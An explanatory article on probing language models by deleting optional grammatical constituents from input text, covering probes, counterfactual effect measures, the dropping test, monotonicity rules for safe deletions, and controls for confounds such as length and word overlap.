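# Deleting optional constituents as causal interventions on text for probing language models

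## Testing what a language model uses by taking something away

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, usually by predicting missing or upcoming words. Its internal workings are hard to interpret, so researchers often test what it relies on by deleting part of the input, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. Deleting words at random tends to leave ungrammatical sentences, and the output may then change because of the bad grammar instead of the missing information. A more careful version deletes only phrases that a sentence can lose and still be grammatical, so the remaining text is fluent but carries less information. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) introduced this version in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, a study of models that judge a claim against a passage of evidence.

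One example concerns Efraim Diveroli, an American former arms dealer. The claim, slightly reworded, is "Efraim Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison", and the evidence is the Wikipedia sentence "Diveroli was sentenced to four years in federal prison". A fact-checking model has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. Given the whole sentence, the right answer is "supports". If the words "in federal prison" are deleted, the right answer is "not enough information", and a model that still answers "supports" must be basing its answer on something other than those words.

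### Representations and probes

The main alternative to editing the text is to look inside the model. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that is often many hundreds long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer updates a word's vector by adding information drawn from the vectors of other words. The word "sentence" therefore starts from the same vocabulary entry in a court report as in a grammar book, but its vectors in the two texts differ a few layers later. The vector for a word or text at a given layer is called its representation, and the model computes its output from the representations at the last layer.

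A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from these vectors. Millière (2024) describes the usual procedure in *Language Models as Models of Language*. Researchers collect sentences with every word labeled, for example by part of speech. They feed the sentences to the model, record the vectors at one layer, and train the probe to predict each label from the matching vector, leaving the model unchanged. They then test the probe on words that were not used to train it. If it does well, they conclude that the vectors contain information about part of speech.

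A probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels, so even a modest conclusion from its score needs a check. The standard check is a control task that assigns labels to words at random, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts. Random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe that learns them easily is probably memorising.

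If the probe passes, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond uses the word.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately created a case in which a probe finds information that a model does not need for its task. Their models learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of models only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe nevertheless recovered tense from these models' representations with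 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was almost the same (80% to 83%) for models trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. These were small models of a type that predates the Transformer, so the percentages are dated, but the logic of the experiment does not depend on the type of model.

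Recent models also fail at tasks when their vectors contain the information they need. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies one such failure, counting the letters in a word. It reports that probes recovered the letter counts with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words absent from the probes' training data. Accuracy dropped below 80% at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer, so too little of the information reached the position where the model needed it.

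Other studies altered the vectors that a probe had picked out. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined how Google's Gemma models make gambling choices after an earlier gain or loss. A probe could detect whether the prompt described that outcome as already realised. Pushing the vectors along the probe's direction did not reliably change the model's choices, and pushing the opposite way did not reverse them. A failed push is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have pushed in the wrong place. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. It took a probe that separates true statements from false ones, split its direction into many smaller features, and switched off different sets of them. A feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Switching off features selected for both alignment and activity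 flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off those selected for alignment alone.

Probes are still useful. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes being extractable as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a property to be used. There is little point in asking whether a model relies on a property that no probe can find, provided the probes were capable of finding it. When a probe does find the property, testing whether the model uses it still takes an experiment that changes something.

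### Intervening and measuring the difference

An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and holds the others fixed to see what changes. This definition comes from the philosophy of science. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, with everything else held constant. When researchers intervene on a model's input, the altered input is called a counterfactual. It differs from the original in one chosen respect, so researchers can use it to test how the model would have answered if only that had been different.

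Restaurant reviews show why the other factors have to stay fixed. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much praise for the food contributes to a model's predicted star ratings. Restaurants with good food may also have good service, so comparing the predictions for reviews that praise the food with those for reviews that don't could credit the food with some of the effect of the service. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, avoided this problem by paying people to rewrite real reviews with one aspect changed and the rest left alone. The resulting collection contains 15,089 texts, based on 2,299 original reviews.

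Some of these edits remove an aspect entirely. In an invented example that the researchers use to explain their data, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has an overall rating of four stars, and deleting the lobster leaves "Excellent decor, but rude waiter", which has three. The praise for the food therefore raised human readers' rating by one star. The difference between a model's ratings of the same two texts shows how much the praise affected the model.

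In general, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the full text and $x'$ the same text without one piece of information. The effect of the removal is

$$f(x') - f(x)$$

and over $n$ pairs of texts the average effect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x'_i) - f(x_i)\right].$$

$f$ stands for the number the researcher takes from the model's output, such as a predicted rating or the probability of one answer. In a made-up example, a fact-checking model gives "supports" a probability of 0.95 on the full Diveroli sentence and 0.30 after the researcher deletes "in federal prison". The effect is 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65, so the verdict depended mostly on that phrase. If the second probability were 0.94, the effect would be −0.01, and the phrase would have made almost no difference.

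Positive and negative changes can cancel out in the average. If a deletion raises the probability by 0.4 in one text and lowers it by 0.4 in another, the average change is zero even though both changes were large. Researchers who only want to know whether deletions affect the probability at all can average the absolute differences instead.

Choosing $x'$ is harder. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, use the same subtraction but treat the edited text as an approximation of the true counterfactual, which is the text the author would have written had the one fact been different. Nobody has access to that text, so every practical method uses a substitute: a human rewrite, a rewrite by another language model, a similar text from the same collection, or the original with some words deleted. The quality of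 the result depends on the substitute. If the edit changes two things at once, the subtraction still yields a number, but it can't be attributed to either change alone.

### Cutting one sentence in several ways

To delete one thing at a time from a sentence, a researcher has to know which words belong together. A constituent is a word or group of words that works as one unit in the structure of a sentence. Linguists draw these units as a tree. For the Diveroli sentence one common analysis looks like this, with S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase:

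```
S
├── NP  Diveroli
└── VP
    ├── was
    └── VP
        ├── sentenced
        └── PP
            ├── to
            └── NP
                ├── NP  four years
                └── PP
                    ├── in
                    └── NP  federal prison
```

Each label in the tree, together with everything below it, is a constituent, and so is each single word. "In federal prison" is a constituent, since the word "there" could replace it. "Years in" is not, because no branch contains only those two words.

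A constituent is optional if deleting it leaves a grammatical sentence that loses only the meaning the constituent added. The table shows several deletions, each made from the full sentence, and whether the remaining evidence is still enough to determine whether Diveroli was sentenced to federal prison.

| Deleted words | What remains | Is the claim still settled? |
|---|---|---|
| four | Diveroli was sentenced to years in federal prison | Yes. The claim does not mention the length of the term. |
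| federal | Diveroli was sentenced to four years in prison | No. It could be a state prison. |
| in federal prison | Diveroli was sentenced to four years | No. The kind of prison is missing, and strictly so is the prison. |
| to four years in federal prison | Diveroli was sentenced | No. The penalty could be a fine. |
| four years | Diveroli was sentenced to in federal prison | No fair test: the sentence is broken. |
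| to four years | Diveroli was sentenced in federal prison | No fair test: the meaning has shifted. |

The two deletions at the bottom fail for different reasons. "Four years" is a constituent, but the sentence is ungrammatical without it, which a grammar checker would catch. "To four years" is not a constituent in this tree. Deleting it leaves a grammatical sentence, so a grammar checker would miss the failure, but "in federal prison" now appears to give the place where the judge passed sentence. Some analyses attach "in federal prison" higher in the tree, which would make "to four years" a constituent, but the change in meaning would still rule out the deletion.

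The verdicts in the table are based on the evidence alone. Most people would guess that "sentenced to four years" means prison, and anyone who knows the case would remember that it was a federal prison. Atanasova and colleagues therefore told their annotators to use no outside knowledge when judging the shortened texts. The instructions, which are reproduced in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, also distinguish two reasons why evidence can still be enough after a deletion. The missing words may have had no bearing on the claim, as with "four", or the remaining text may repeat them. If a second sentence of evidence mentioned Diveroli's release from federal prison, deleting the phrase from the first would change little, even for a model that depends heavily on that information.

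The effect formula measures whether the model's output depends on the deleted phrase, while these human verdicts record whether it should. A model makes an error if it still answers "supports" after "federal" is deleted, because the evidence then has a gap. It also makes an error if it switches to "not enough information" after "four" is deleted, because that detail is unimportant. Distinguishing such errors from sound behaviour requires both measurements.

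### The text or the vectors

A researcher can remove something from either the text or the model's representations of it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) divides the model into an encoder $h$, which turns the text into representations, and a classifier $c$, which turns representations into an answer, so that $f(x) = c(h(x))$. Editing the text replaces $x$ with $x'$, and every layer of the model then processes the shorter sentence. Editing the representations leaves the text unchanged and replaces $h(x)$ with a version without some property. Elazar and colleagues edited the representations, in a method they call amnesic probing, partly because they considered changing the input harder.

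The choice between editing the text and editing the vectors also affects what can be removed. Deleting "federal" removes a fact about Diveroli's punishment. No deletion could remove the fact that "prison" is a noun while keeping the word, but researchers can try to do this by editing the vectors.

Atanasova and colleagues contrast their deletions with amnesic probing, which intervenes on vectors. They argue that text is more complicated to edit than a vector because it consists of discrete words. They rely on linguistic rules for optional constituents to keep the remaining text fluent and its meaning intact.

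## Linguistic rules for which phrases can be removed

Atanasova and colleagues credit their definition of an optional phrase to the linguist Paul Garvin, who devised the dropping test in the 1950s. Garvin used a narrower criterion, which was whether speakers would accept the shortened sentence. Speakers will accept many sentences even when the deletion has reversed their meaning.

### The dropping test

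Garvin (1964), in *The Impact of Language Data Processing on Linguistic Analysis*, describes a deletion test for analysing unfamiliar languages. A linguist takes an utterance containing two units, A and B, leaves out A, and asks a native speaker whether the result is acceptable. If it is, A depends on B. For example, a speaker will accept "She drank cold water" without "cold" but not without "water", so "cold" depends on "water". Instead of asking a speaker, the linguist can look for the shortened utterance in a collection of texts.

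Garvin also worked out how a computer might run the test, and concluded that it could not do so on raw text. With no speaker to consult, the program could test whether "The tired clerk filed the report" can lose "tired" only by looking for "The clerk filed the report" elsewhere in the text. It would have to find both versions often enough to rule out coincidence. Few sentences of that length recur, so the text would have to be enormous. The program would also have to compare every string of $n$ words with the strings of $n-1$ words, for every $n$ up to the length of the longest sentence. Garvin expected "a computer run of quite unmanageable proportions".

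A linguist in the field avoids all this by choosing which sentence and which unit to test. Garvin proposed that the computer postpone the test until it had sorted the words into classes. It could then compare "article, adjective, noun, verb" with "article, noun, verb". Those patterns recur constantly, and the number of classes is small. Atanasova and colleagues also start by classifying words, using software to label parts of speech and parse the sentence before they delete anything.

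### Adjuncts and complements

In "She ate in the kitchen", the phrase "in the kitchen" is an adjunct, an optional modifier, so it can be deleted. In "She put it in the kitchen", the same phrase is a complement, a phrase that another word requires or selects, here the verb "put". Deleting it leaves "She put it", which is incomplete. A program that deletes every prepositional phrase will therefore damage some sentences but not others, even when the deleted phrases are identical.

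The dropping test does not fully separate adjuncts from complements, because many complements are optional. "Fred ate a hamburger" can lose its object. "Diveroli was sentenced to four years in federal prison" can lose everything after "sentenced", although "sentenced" selects a phrase with "to". Linguists use further tests for these cases, such as moving the phrase into a clause with "which happened". "She ate, which happened in the kitchen" is clumsy but possible, while "Fred ate, which happened a hamburger" is not, so "a hamburger" is an optional complement. This test is also sometimes wrong, particularly for adverbs of manner.

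An optional complement is riskier to delete than an adjunct because readers fill the gap in different ways. After "Fred ate", they assume only that he ate something. With other verbs, they look for the missing complement in the context. If a researcher deletes "about the sale" from "Her brother sold the house. She found out about the sale", readers will still understand that she found out about the sale, so the deletion does not remove that information. With some verbs, the deletion changes the verb's sense altogether, as when "She runs the company" becomes "She runs".

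Angeli, Johnson Premkumar and Manning (2015), in *Leveraging Linguistic Structure For Open Domain Information Extraction*, had to make such decisions automatically, because their software shortens sentences in order to extract simple facts from them. They point out that "Alice played baseball on Sunday" can lose "baseball", whereas "Obama signed the bill on Sunday" turns into the awkward "Obama signed on Sunday". Their solution was statistical. From a large collection of parsed text they estimated the probability $p$ that a given kind of phrase accompanies a given verb in a similar context, and they scored each deletion as

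$$s = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p}{K}\right), \qquad K = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A type of phrase that appears with the verb at least a third of the time scores 0, meaning the software should not remove it. One that appears 5% of the time scores 0.85. Frequency only approximates necessity, since "ate" often has an object but is grammatical without one.

### What omission shows about structure

Textbooks also use omission to show that a string of words is a constituent. *Tests for constituents* (Osborne, 2018) surveys several dozen books on linguistics and grammar and lists fifteen such tests. Ten of the books use omission. According to Osborne, a string is likely to be a constituent if the sentence is acceptable without it and there is "no major shift in meaning". For example, "Frank has been working on the first problem at night" can become "Frank has been working on the problem", which suggests that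 "first" and "at night" are constituents.

A phrase that cannot be omitted may still be a constituent. For example, "the customers" cannot be deleted from "Drunks would put off the customers", but it can move to the position after "It is" in "It is the customers that drunks would put off", which normally only a constituent can do. Osborne therefore describes omission as a test only for optional constituents.

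Passing the deletion test doesn't prove that the deleted words form a single unit either. Frank's sentence survives the loss of both "first" and "at night", which are clearly separate units because other words stand between them. Adjacent adjuncts are easier to mistake for one unit. "She left on Monday by train" can become "She left", but "on Monday by train" is two phrases with two facts, so the deletion changes two things at once.

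Osborne's larger argument concerns two rival ways of drawing sentence structure. A phrase-structure tree, like the one for the Diveroli sentence above, combines words into noun phrases, verb phrases and so on. A dependency tree attaches each word directly to another word, and a constituent is a word together with everything beneath it. Some strings are therefore constituents only in the phrase-structure tree, such as "customers" within "the customers". Osborne thinks most tests favour dependency trees. The dispute hardly matters for deletion, because most of the contested strings can't be deleted from any sentence. For example, deleting "customers" leaves "Drunks would put off the", which is ungrammatical.

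### Three demands on the shortened text

Researchers who delete phrases usually want three things at once:

- The remainder is grammatical.
- The original entails the remainder, meaning that whenever the original is true, the remainder is true as well.
- The remainder does not reverse the original's stance on a claim, for instance by refuting what the original supported.

Atanasova and colleagues mention all three when they describe their deletions. Garvin's test guarantees only the first, as some invented examples show. Square brackets mark the deleted words.

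| Deletion | Claim | Grammatical? | Entailed? | Verdict before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She put it [in the kitchen] | She put it in the kitchen | No | No fair test | No fair test |
| She ate [in the kitchen] | She ate in the kitchen | Yes | Yes | Supports, then not enough information |
| She [never] taught physics | She taught physics | Yes | No | Refutes, then supports |
| The [alleged] thief fled to Spain | A thief fled to Spain | Yes | No | Not enough information, then supports |

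The second demand is the strongest of the three for grammatical remainders, because it guarantees the third. Let $E$ be the original evidence, $E'$ the remainder and $C$ the claim, and write $\models$ for "entails". Taken strictly, "supports" means $E \models C$ and "refutes" means $E \models \neg C$. If $E \models E'$ and $E' \models C$, then $E \models C$, and the same holds with $\neg C$ in place of $C$. So whenever the remainder supports or refutes the claim, the original does the same, assuming that the original does not contradict itself. A deletion that meets the second demand can turn a verdict into "not enough information", but it cannot reverse a verdict or create one.

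Meeting the third requirement does not guarantee meeting the second. For example, deleting "alleged" makes inconclusive evidence support the claim, without any reversal between "supports" and "refutes".

Deleting a word like "alleged" adds information and can strengthen the evidence in a text. Atanasova and colleagues had people judge the shortened texts afresh, so such a deletion need not produce a wrong label. But it can't show how a model reacts to missing information, because it doesn't simply remove information.

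### When dropping a modifier preserves truth

Most modifiers narrow what they modify. Red cars are a subset of cars, so deleting "red" from "red car" leaves a more general term. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) assume by default that deletions have this effect. Natural logic is a set of rules for drawing inferences from the words and structure of sentences without first translating them into formal logic.

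Whether a more general phrase makes a sentence weaker depends on the phrase's position. Replacing a term with a more general one preserves truth in an upward-monotone position, but in a downward-monotone position truth is guaranteed only if the new term is more specific. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) illustrates the downward case with negation. "Mary didn't eat cookies" entails "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies", but the reverse does not hold, because she may have eaten other cookies. Deleting "chocolate" from the second sentence therefore produces a stronger statement that may be false.

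Let $N$ be the set of things a noun describes, $M \cap N$ the subset that remains when a modifier narrows it, and $B$ the set of things the verb phrase describes. Deleting the modifier replaces $M \cap N$ with $N$.

- "Some" means that the two sets overlap. If $(M \cap N) \cap B$ has a member, that member is also in $N \cap B$, so the sentence stays true.
- "Every" means that the first set lies inside the second. $M \cap N \subseteq B$ says nothing about members of $N$ outside $M$, so the sentence can become false.
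- "No" means that the sets do not overlap. An empty $(M \cap N) \cap B$ leaves open whether $N \cap B$ is empty.
- "At most $k$" sets a ceiling on the size of the overlap. $N \cap B$ is at least as large as $(M \cap N) \cap B$, and it may exceed the ceiling.

A club has ten members, four of them new. All four new members voted, and so did two of the others. "Some new members voted", "Every new member voted", "At most four new members voted" and "No new member abstained" are all true. Deleting "new" leaves the first sentence true but makes the other three false, because six of the ten members voted and four did not.

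The rest of the sentence has its own rule. "Every member voted by post" entails "Every member voted", because everyone who voted by post voted. So in "Every new member voted by post" a researcher can safely delete "by post" but not "new". *HELP* (2019), a dataset of such inferences, applies the same reasoning to adverbs. If some boys are happily dancing, then some people are dancing. With "no" in place of "some", the adverb has to stay, since boys who are not dancing happily may still be dancing.

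Chen and Gao (2021), in *Monotonicity Marking from Universal Dependency Trees*, wrote software that marks these positions automatically. Their classification of common determiners has the following consequences for deleting an ordinary modifier:

| Determiner | Modifier of the noun | Modifier in the verb phrase |
|---|---|---|
| some, a, several | Safe | Safe |
| every, each, all | Can strengthen | Safe |
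| no, at most, less than | Can strengthen | Can strengthen |
| most | No inference either way | Safe |
| few | No inference either way | Can strengthen |
| the, this | No inference either way | Safe |
| exactly *n* | No inference either way | No inference either way |

Other words reverse the direction too, including "not", "without", "refuse" and "if" (for the clause that "if" introduces). When one such word falls within the scope of another, the reversals cancel. MacCartney and Manning give the example "Nobody can enter without a valid passport", which entails "Nobody can enter without a passport". "Without" reverses the direction once and "nobody" reverses it back, so deleting "valid" is safe. As a rule of thumb, a deletion is safe if the number of reversals is even and unsafe if it is odd, as long as no word above the deleted phrase in the tree blocks inference in both directions.

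Some general statements behave as if they contained a word like "every", even though they don't. "The drug is safe in small doses" means roughly that every small dose is safe. "In small doses" restricts this unspoken "every", so deleting what looks like a harmless adjunct leaves a much stronger claim, "The drug is safe". "The shop is closed on Sundays" has the same problem. A program that checks for determiners like "every" can easily miss these cases.

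### NeuralLog's deletion rule

Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, turned the marks into an editing procedure. NeuralLog is a program that decides whether one sentence follows from another by editing the first, step by step, until it matches the second. It handles modifiers as follows:

1. A parser turns the sentence into a dependency tree.
2. Chen and Gao's software marks each word as upward, downward or neither.
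3. The program works its way down the tree. At a word with an upward mark it can delete a modifier, along with everything beneath that modifier. At a word with a downward mark it can insert a modifier instead.

In "A woman who is beautiful is walking in the rain", the word "woman" has an upward mark, so the program can delete "who is beautiful". If the sentence began with "every", "woman" would have a downward mark and the program would keep the clause. Only the deleting half of the procedure is relevant to deletion experiments, because the inserting half makes phrases more specific.

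NeuralLog correctly answered 93.4% of 5,382 sentence pairs that test monotonicity, including 93.9% of the downward pairs. BERT, a Transformer model that Google released in 2018, got only 22.8% of the downward pairs right after training on a general collection of inference examples. BERT's score is weak evidence about current models, and NeuralLog's score reflects synonym swaps and paraphrase detection as well as deletion. Still, a program that deleted modifiers without regard to position could not have scored so well on the downward pairs.

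The procedure depends on the parser. Chen and colleagues attribute many of NeuralLog's errors to incorrect parse trees. In one case, the parser produced two separate trees for a sentence about "a black, red, white and pink dress". In a deletion experiment, an incorrect tree could make the program delete the wrong words, or delete the right words in the wrong position.

### Modifiers that do not narrow

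Polarity marks describe a position in the sentence, regardless of the modifier there, so they are a reliable guide only if the modifier narrows the meaning. MacCartney and Manning distinguish two kinds of modifier that don't: those like "alleged", where the description left after deletion may or may not apply (an alleged thief may or may not be a thief), and those like "former", where it cannot apply (a former student is no longer a student). Angeli and colleagues prevent their software from deleting any adjective on a list of such words, so it never shortens "Enemies give fake praise" to "Enemies give praise".

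A list of adjectives does not cover "toy gun", because "toy" is a noun. "Police found a toy gun in his bag" does not support the claim that he was carrying a gun, but it does once "toy" is deleted. A more general check is whether everything that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Every skilful surgeon is a surgeon, so "skilful" passes, even though the surgeon may not be skilful at other things. A toy gun is not a gun in the relevant sense, so "toy" fails. The same check applies to numbers. Angeli and colleagues note that "about 200" is more general than "200", so deleting "about" makes the statement more precise than the evidence warrants.

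Software that goes by part of speech alone will treat "never" like "recently", since both are adverbs. But deleting "never" turns "She never taught physics" into "She taught physics", which contradicts the original. NeuralLog's rule would keep the adverb, provided that the marking software recognises "never" as a negation and puts a downward mark on "taught". "Almost" and "probably" need separate treatment, because "She almost drowned" implies that she survived, and "She probably taught physics" leaves open whether she did.

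### Clauses that identify, report or set conditions

A restrictive relative clause identifies which person or thing the sentence is about. The University of Pennsylvania's online syntax textbook explains this with the phrase "the cat that chased the rat". "Cat" stands for the set of all cats, and the clause narrows this set to the cats that chased the rat. "The" then picks out one member of the smaller set. Without the clause, "the" applies to the set of all cats, and readers may think of a different one. Chen and Gao therefore allow no inference for a noun after "the".

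A clause set off by commas, as in "The cat, which chased the rat, is asleep", can be deleted safely because the reader already knows which cat it is and the clause only adds a fact. Even without commas, context often makes a deletion harmless. If a passage mentions only one man, deleting "tall" from "The tall man left" won't confuse anyone. A program that never deletes a modifier after "the" will therefore reject many good deletions along with the bad ones.

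Clauses that follow verbs of saying cause trouble in two ways. In "The lawyer said that the judge had resigned", the clause beginning with "that" is a complement, and without it only the incomplete "The lawyer said" remains. Deleting the first four words instead leaves "The judge had resigned". That is a good sentence, but the original does not entail it, because the lawyer may have been lying or mistaken. The verb decides the matter. If the lawyer *knew* that the judge had resigned, then the judge had resigned. MacCartney and Manning sort such verbs by what happens when they disappear:

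| Original | Without the verb | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| He managed to escape | He escaped | Each entails the other |
| He was forced to sell | He sold | The original entails the remainder |
| He was permitted to live | He lived | The remainder entails the original |
| He refused to fight | He fought | They cannot both be true |
| He wanted to fly | He flew | Neither settles the other |

Conditional clauses are easier to misjudge, because they are adjuncts and pass the dropping test. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" is still grammatical without its first half, but it does not entail "The lawyer danced." McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used sentences like this to test whether models treat a sentence as entailing all of its constituents. BERT got none of the examples of this type right. A likely reason is that its training data, a large collection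 of sentence pairs, contained few counterexamples. McCoy and colleagues counted 1,004 pairs in which the second sentence was a constituent of the first and followed from it, but only 58 in which such a constituent did not follow. A deletion rule that treats all adjuncts as removable could look as good as BERT did if researchers checked it only on ordinary examples.

A time clause, unlike an "if" clause, can usually be removed safely. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" entails that the senator ran. Both types are adverbial clauses, so software has to check the conjunction to tell them apart.

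### Words left without their licenser

Negative-polarity items, such as "any" and "ever", need a licenser elsewhere in the sentence, which is an expression that typically creates a downward-monotone environment. Deleting the licenser makes the sentence ungrammatical, as when "She never taught any physics" becomes "She taught any physics", or "At most three students ever complained" becomes "Three students ever complained". A speaker or a good grammar checker will catch these errors. Deleting "never" from "She never taught physics" is riskier, because the result is grammatical and has no sign that a negation was removed.

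Negative-polarity items such as "ever" can help a researcher who is unsure whether a position is downward. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* cites psychological experiments in which people's judgments about monotonicity predicted whether they accepted a negative-polarity item in the same place. "Every student who ever failed an exam resat it" sounds natural, which suggests that the noun phrase after "every" is a downward position and should keep its modifiers. By contrast, "Some student who ever failed an exam resat it" sounds wrong. The check is rough because questions also allow "ever".

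Deleting a phrase can similarly remove a pronoun's antecedent. Without its relative clause, "Every student who failed an exam resat it" becomes "Every student resat it", which is a stronger claim and has nothing for "it" to refer to.

### An order for checking deletions

The checks below are ordered from structure to meaning. The example sentence is "The former director said in March that every new employee had signed a contract."

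1. **Select one constituent.** Take a word or phrase with everything that depends on it, and nothing else. "In March" qualifies, and "March that every" does not.
2. **Read what remains.** Reject the deletion if the remainder is ungrammatical, if the verb has changed its sense, or if a word such as "any" or "it" has lost its support. Deleting the clause that begins with "that" fails here.
3. **Check the modifier.** Reject it if it does not narrow what it modifies. "Former" fails, because a former director is not a director.
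4. **Check the position.** Look for words higher in the tree that reverse or block inference. "New" fails because of "every". If the only obstacle is "the" or "this", accept the deletion when the context already identifies the person or thing.
5. **Look for conditions and limits.** Reject an "if" clause, or a phrase like "in small doses" that restricts a general statement. Also reject a deletion that turns a report into a fact, such as cutting everything before "every".
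6. **Compare the verdicts.** The verdict on the claim should stay the same or become "not enough information". Any other change means that an earlier check missed something. "In March" passes: the full sentence supports the claim that a former director made a statement in March, and the shortened one leaves the month open.

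## Why text is harder to intervene on than vectors

A researcher can change a vector by as little as they like. If $h$ is the representation of a sentence and $v$ is a direction that a probe has found for tense, the next layer can process $h + 0.01v$ as easily as $h$. The model's output also varies smoothly with $h$, so it has a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the vector increases. The researcher can use the gradient to look for a small change that has the desired effect.

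Sentences can only be changed in whole words, so there is nothing halfway between "a talented programmer" and "a programmer". The model represents each word as a vector, and its output has a gradient with respect to that vector, but a step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The gradient is still useful for estimating which deletions will matter. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) used it this way and found that it selected the same words for removal as testing each deletion in turn. Measuring the actual effect still requires deleting the word and running the model.

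Trying every edit quickly becomes impractical as sentences get longer. A 14-word sentence has 16,382 versions with some but not all of its words missing, and a 30-word sentence has over a billion. Replacements are even more numerous. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so there are about 85 billion ways to replace two words in a 14-word sentence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, could search all possible deletions only for texts of about ten words or fewer. Deleting only optional constituents makes the search much smaller, since a sentence has only a handful of them.

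Many properties have no phrase of their own to delete. In "The editors were tired", both "editors" and "were" mark the plural, and the sentence needs both words. Broader properties are spread across more of the text. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) point out in *CausaLM* that a classifier could probably still work out which politician an article was about if someone deleted the politician's name.

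### What else changes when two words go

Even when a property has its own phrase, deleting the phrase changes other things too. One of Atanasova and colleagues' examples comes from FEVER, a large collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The claim is "Christa McAuliffe taught social studies", and the evidence includes "She took a teaching position as a social studies teacher at Concord High School". Suppose a researcher deletes "social studies" from the evidence and a model switches from "supports" to "not enough information". The missing subject may have caused the switch, but the deletion made four other changes that could also explain it.

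| What else changes | In this example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The sentence shrinks from 14 words to 12. | Delete "at Concord High School", which is longer and irrelevant to the claim. |
| Word positions | "Teacher" moves from tenth place to eighth. | Hide the two words from the model but keep their places. |
| Overlap with the claim | The evidence and its page title contain four of the claim's five words before the deletion and two after it. | Put the words back where they do not settle the claim: "a teacher at Concord High School, which had a social studies department". |
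| How usual the sentence is | "A teaching position as a teacher" is oddly repetitive. | Make another deletion that leaves an equally odd sentence, or train the model on shortened texts. |

Word overlap is a plausible alternative explanation for results on FEVER. Atanasova and colleagues report that claims share 69% of their words with the evidence when it supports them, 59% when it refutes them and 54% when it is insufficient. A model that only counted shared words would therefore tend to give the right answer after this deletion.

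A researcher can control for position with the model's attention mask, which determines which words the other words can draw information from. Hase and colleagues set the mask to zero for the words they want to remove, so the sentence keeps its length and every other word keeps its position.

For length, the best comparison is an irrelevant optional constituent, because deleting it also leaves a fluent sentence. Some sentences have none, so researchers often delete random words or spans of equal length instead. If $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ are the texts left by $m$ control deletions, the effect of the target deletion beyond that of the controls is

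$$\left[f(x') - f(x)\right] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[f(x^{(j)}) - f(x)\right] = f(x') - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x^{(j)}).$$

In a made-up example, the probability of "supports" is 0.95 with the full evidence and 0.40 without "social studies". Three control deletions give 0.93, 0.90 and 0.87, an average of 0.90. The controlled effect is therefore 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50, compared with a raw effect of 0.40 − 0.95 = −0.55. Controls that delete random spans can overcorrect. They often break the grammar, and if that alone lowers the probability, subtracting their effect makes the target phrase look less important than it is.

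Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, show how misleading a deletion test can be without a comparison to random deletions. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, most of them much newer than BERT. For each text, they kept the 20% of words that a standard method ranked as most important, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They then repeated the test with 50 random sets of the same number of words. In 18 of 56 English tests, more than half of the random sets did at least as well as the supposedly important words.

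### Questions cut down to one word

A model may also keep its answer after a deletion removes information that a person would need. Feng and colleagues showed this with a procedure called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a question until any further removal would have changed the model's answer, while leaving the passage containing the answer intact.

One passage in the SQuAD question collection says that Nikola Tesla received $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Feng and colleagues reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. SQuAD questions typically shrank to one or two words. People's scores, which gave partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one, fell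 from 81 on the full questions to 32 on the reduced ones. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced question next to one shortened at random, they preferred each about half the time.

In another example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the passage gives practice sites for two teams. The first word removed was "Broncos", and without it nobody could tell which team the question was about. The model still gave the same answer, and its confidence barely changed.

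A word's importance to the model depends on which other words are present. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of making several deletions at once by simply adding up the effects of each deletion alone.

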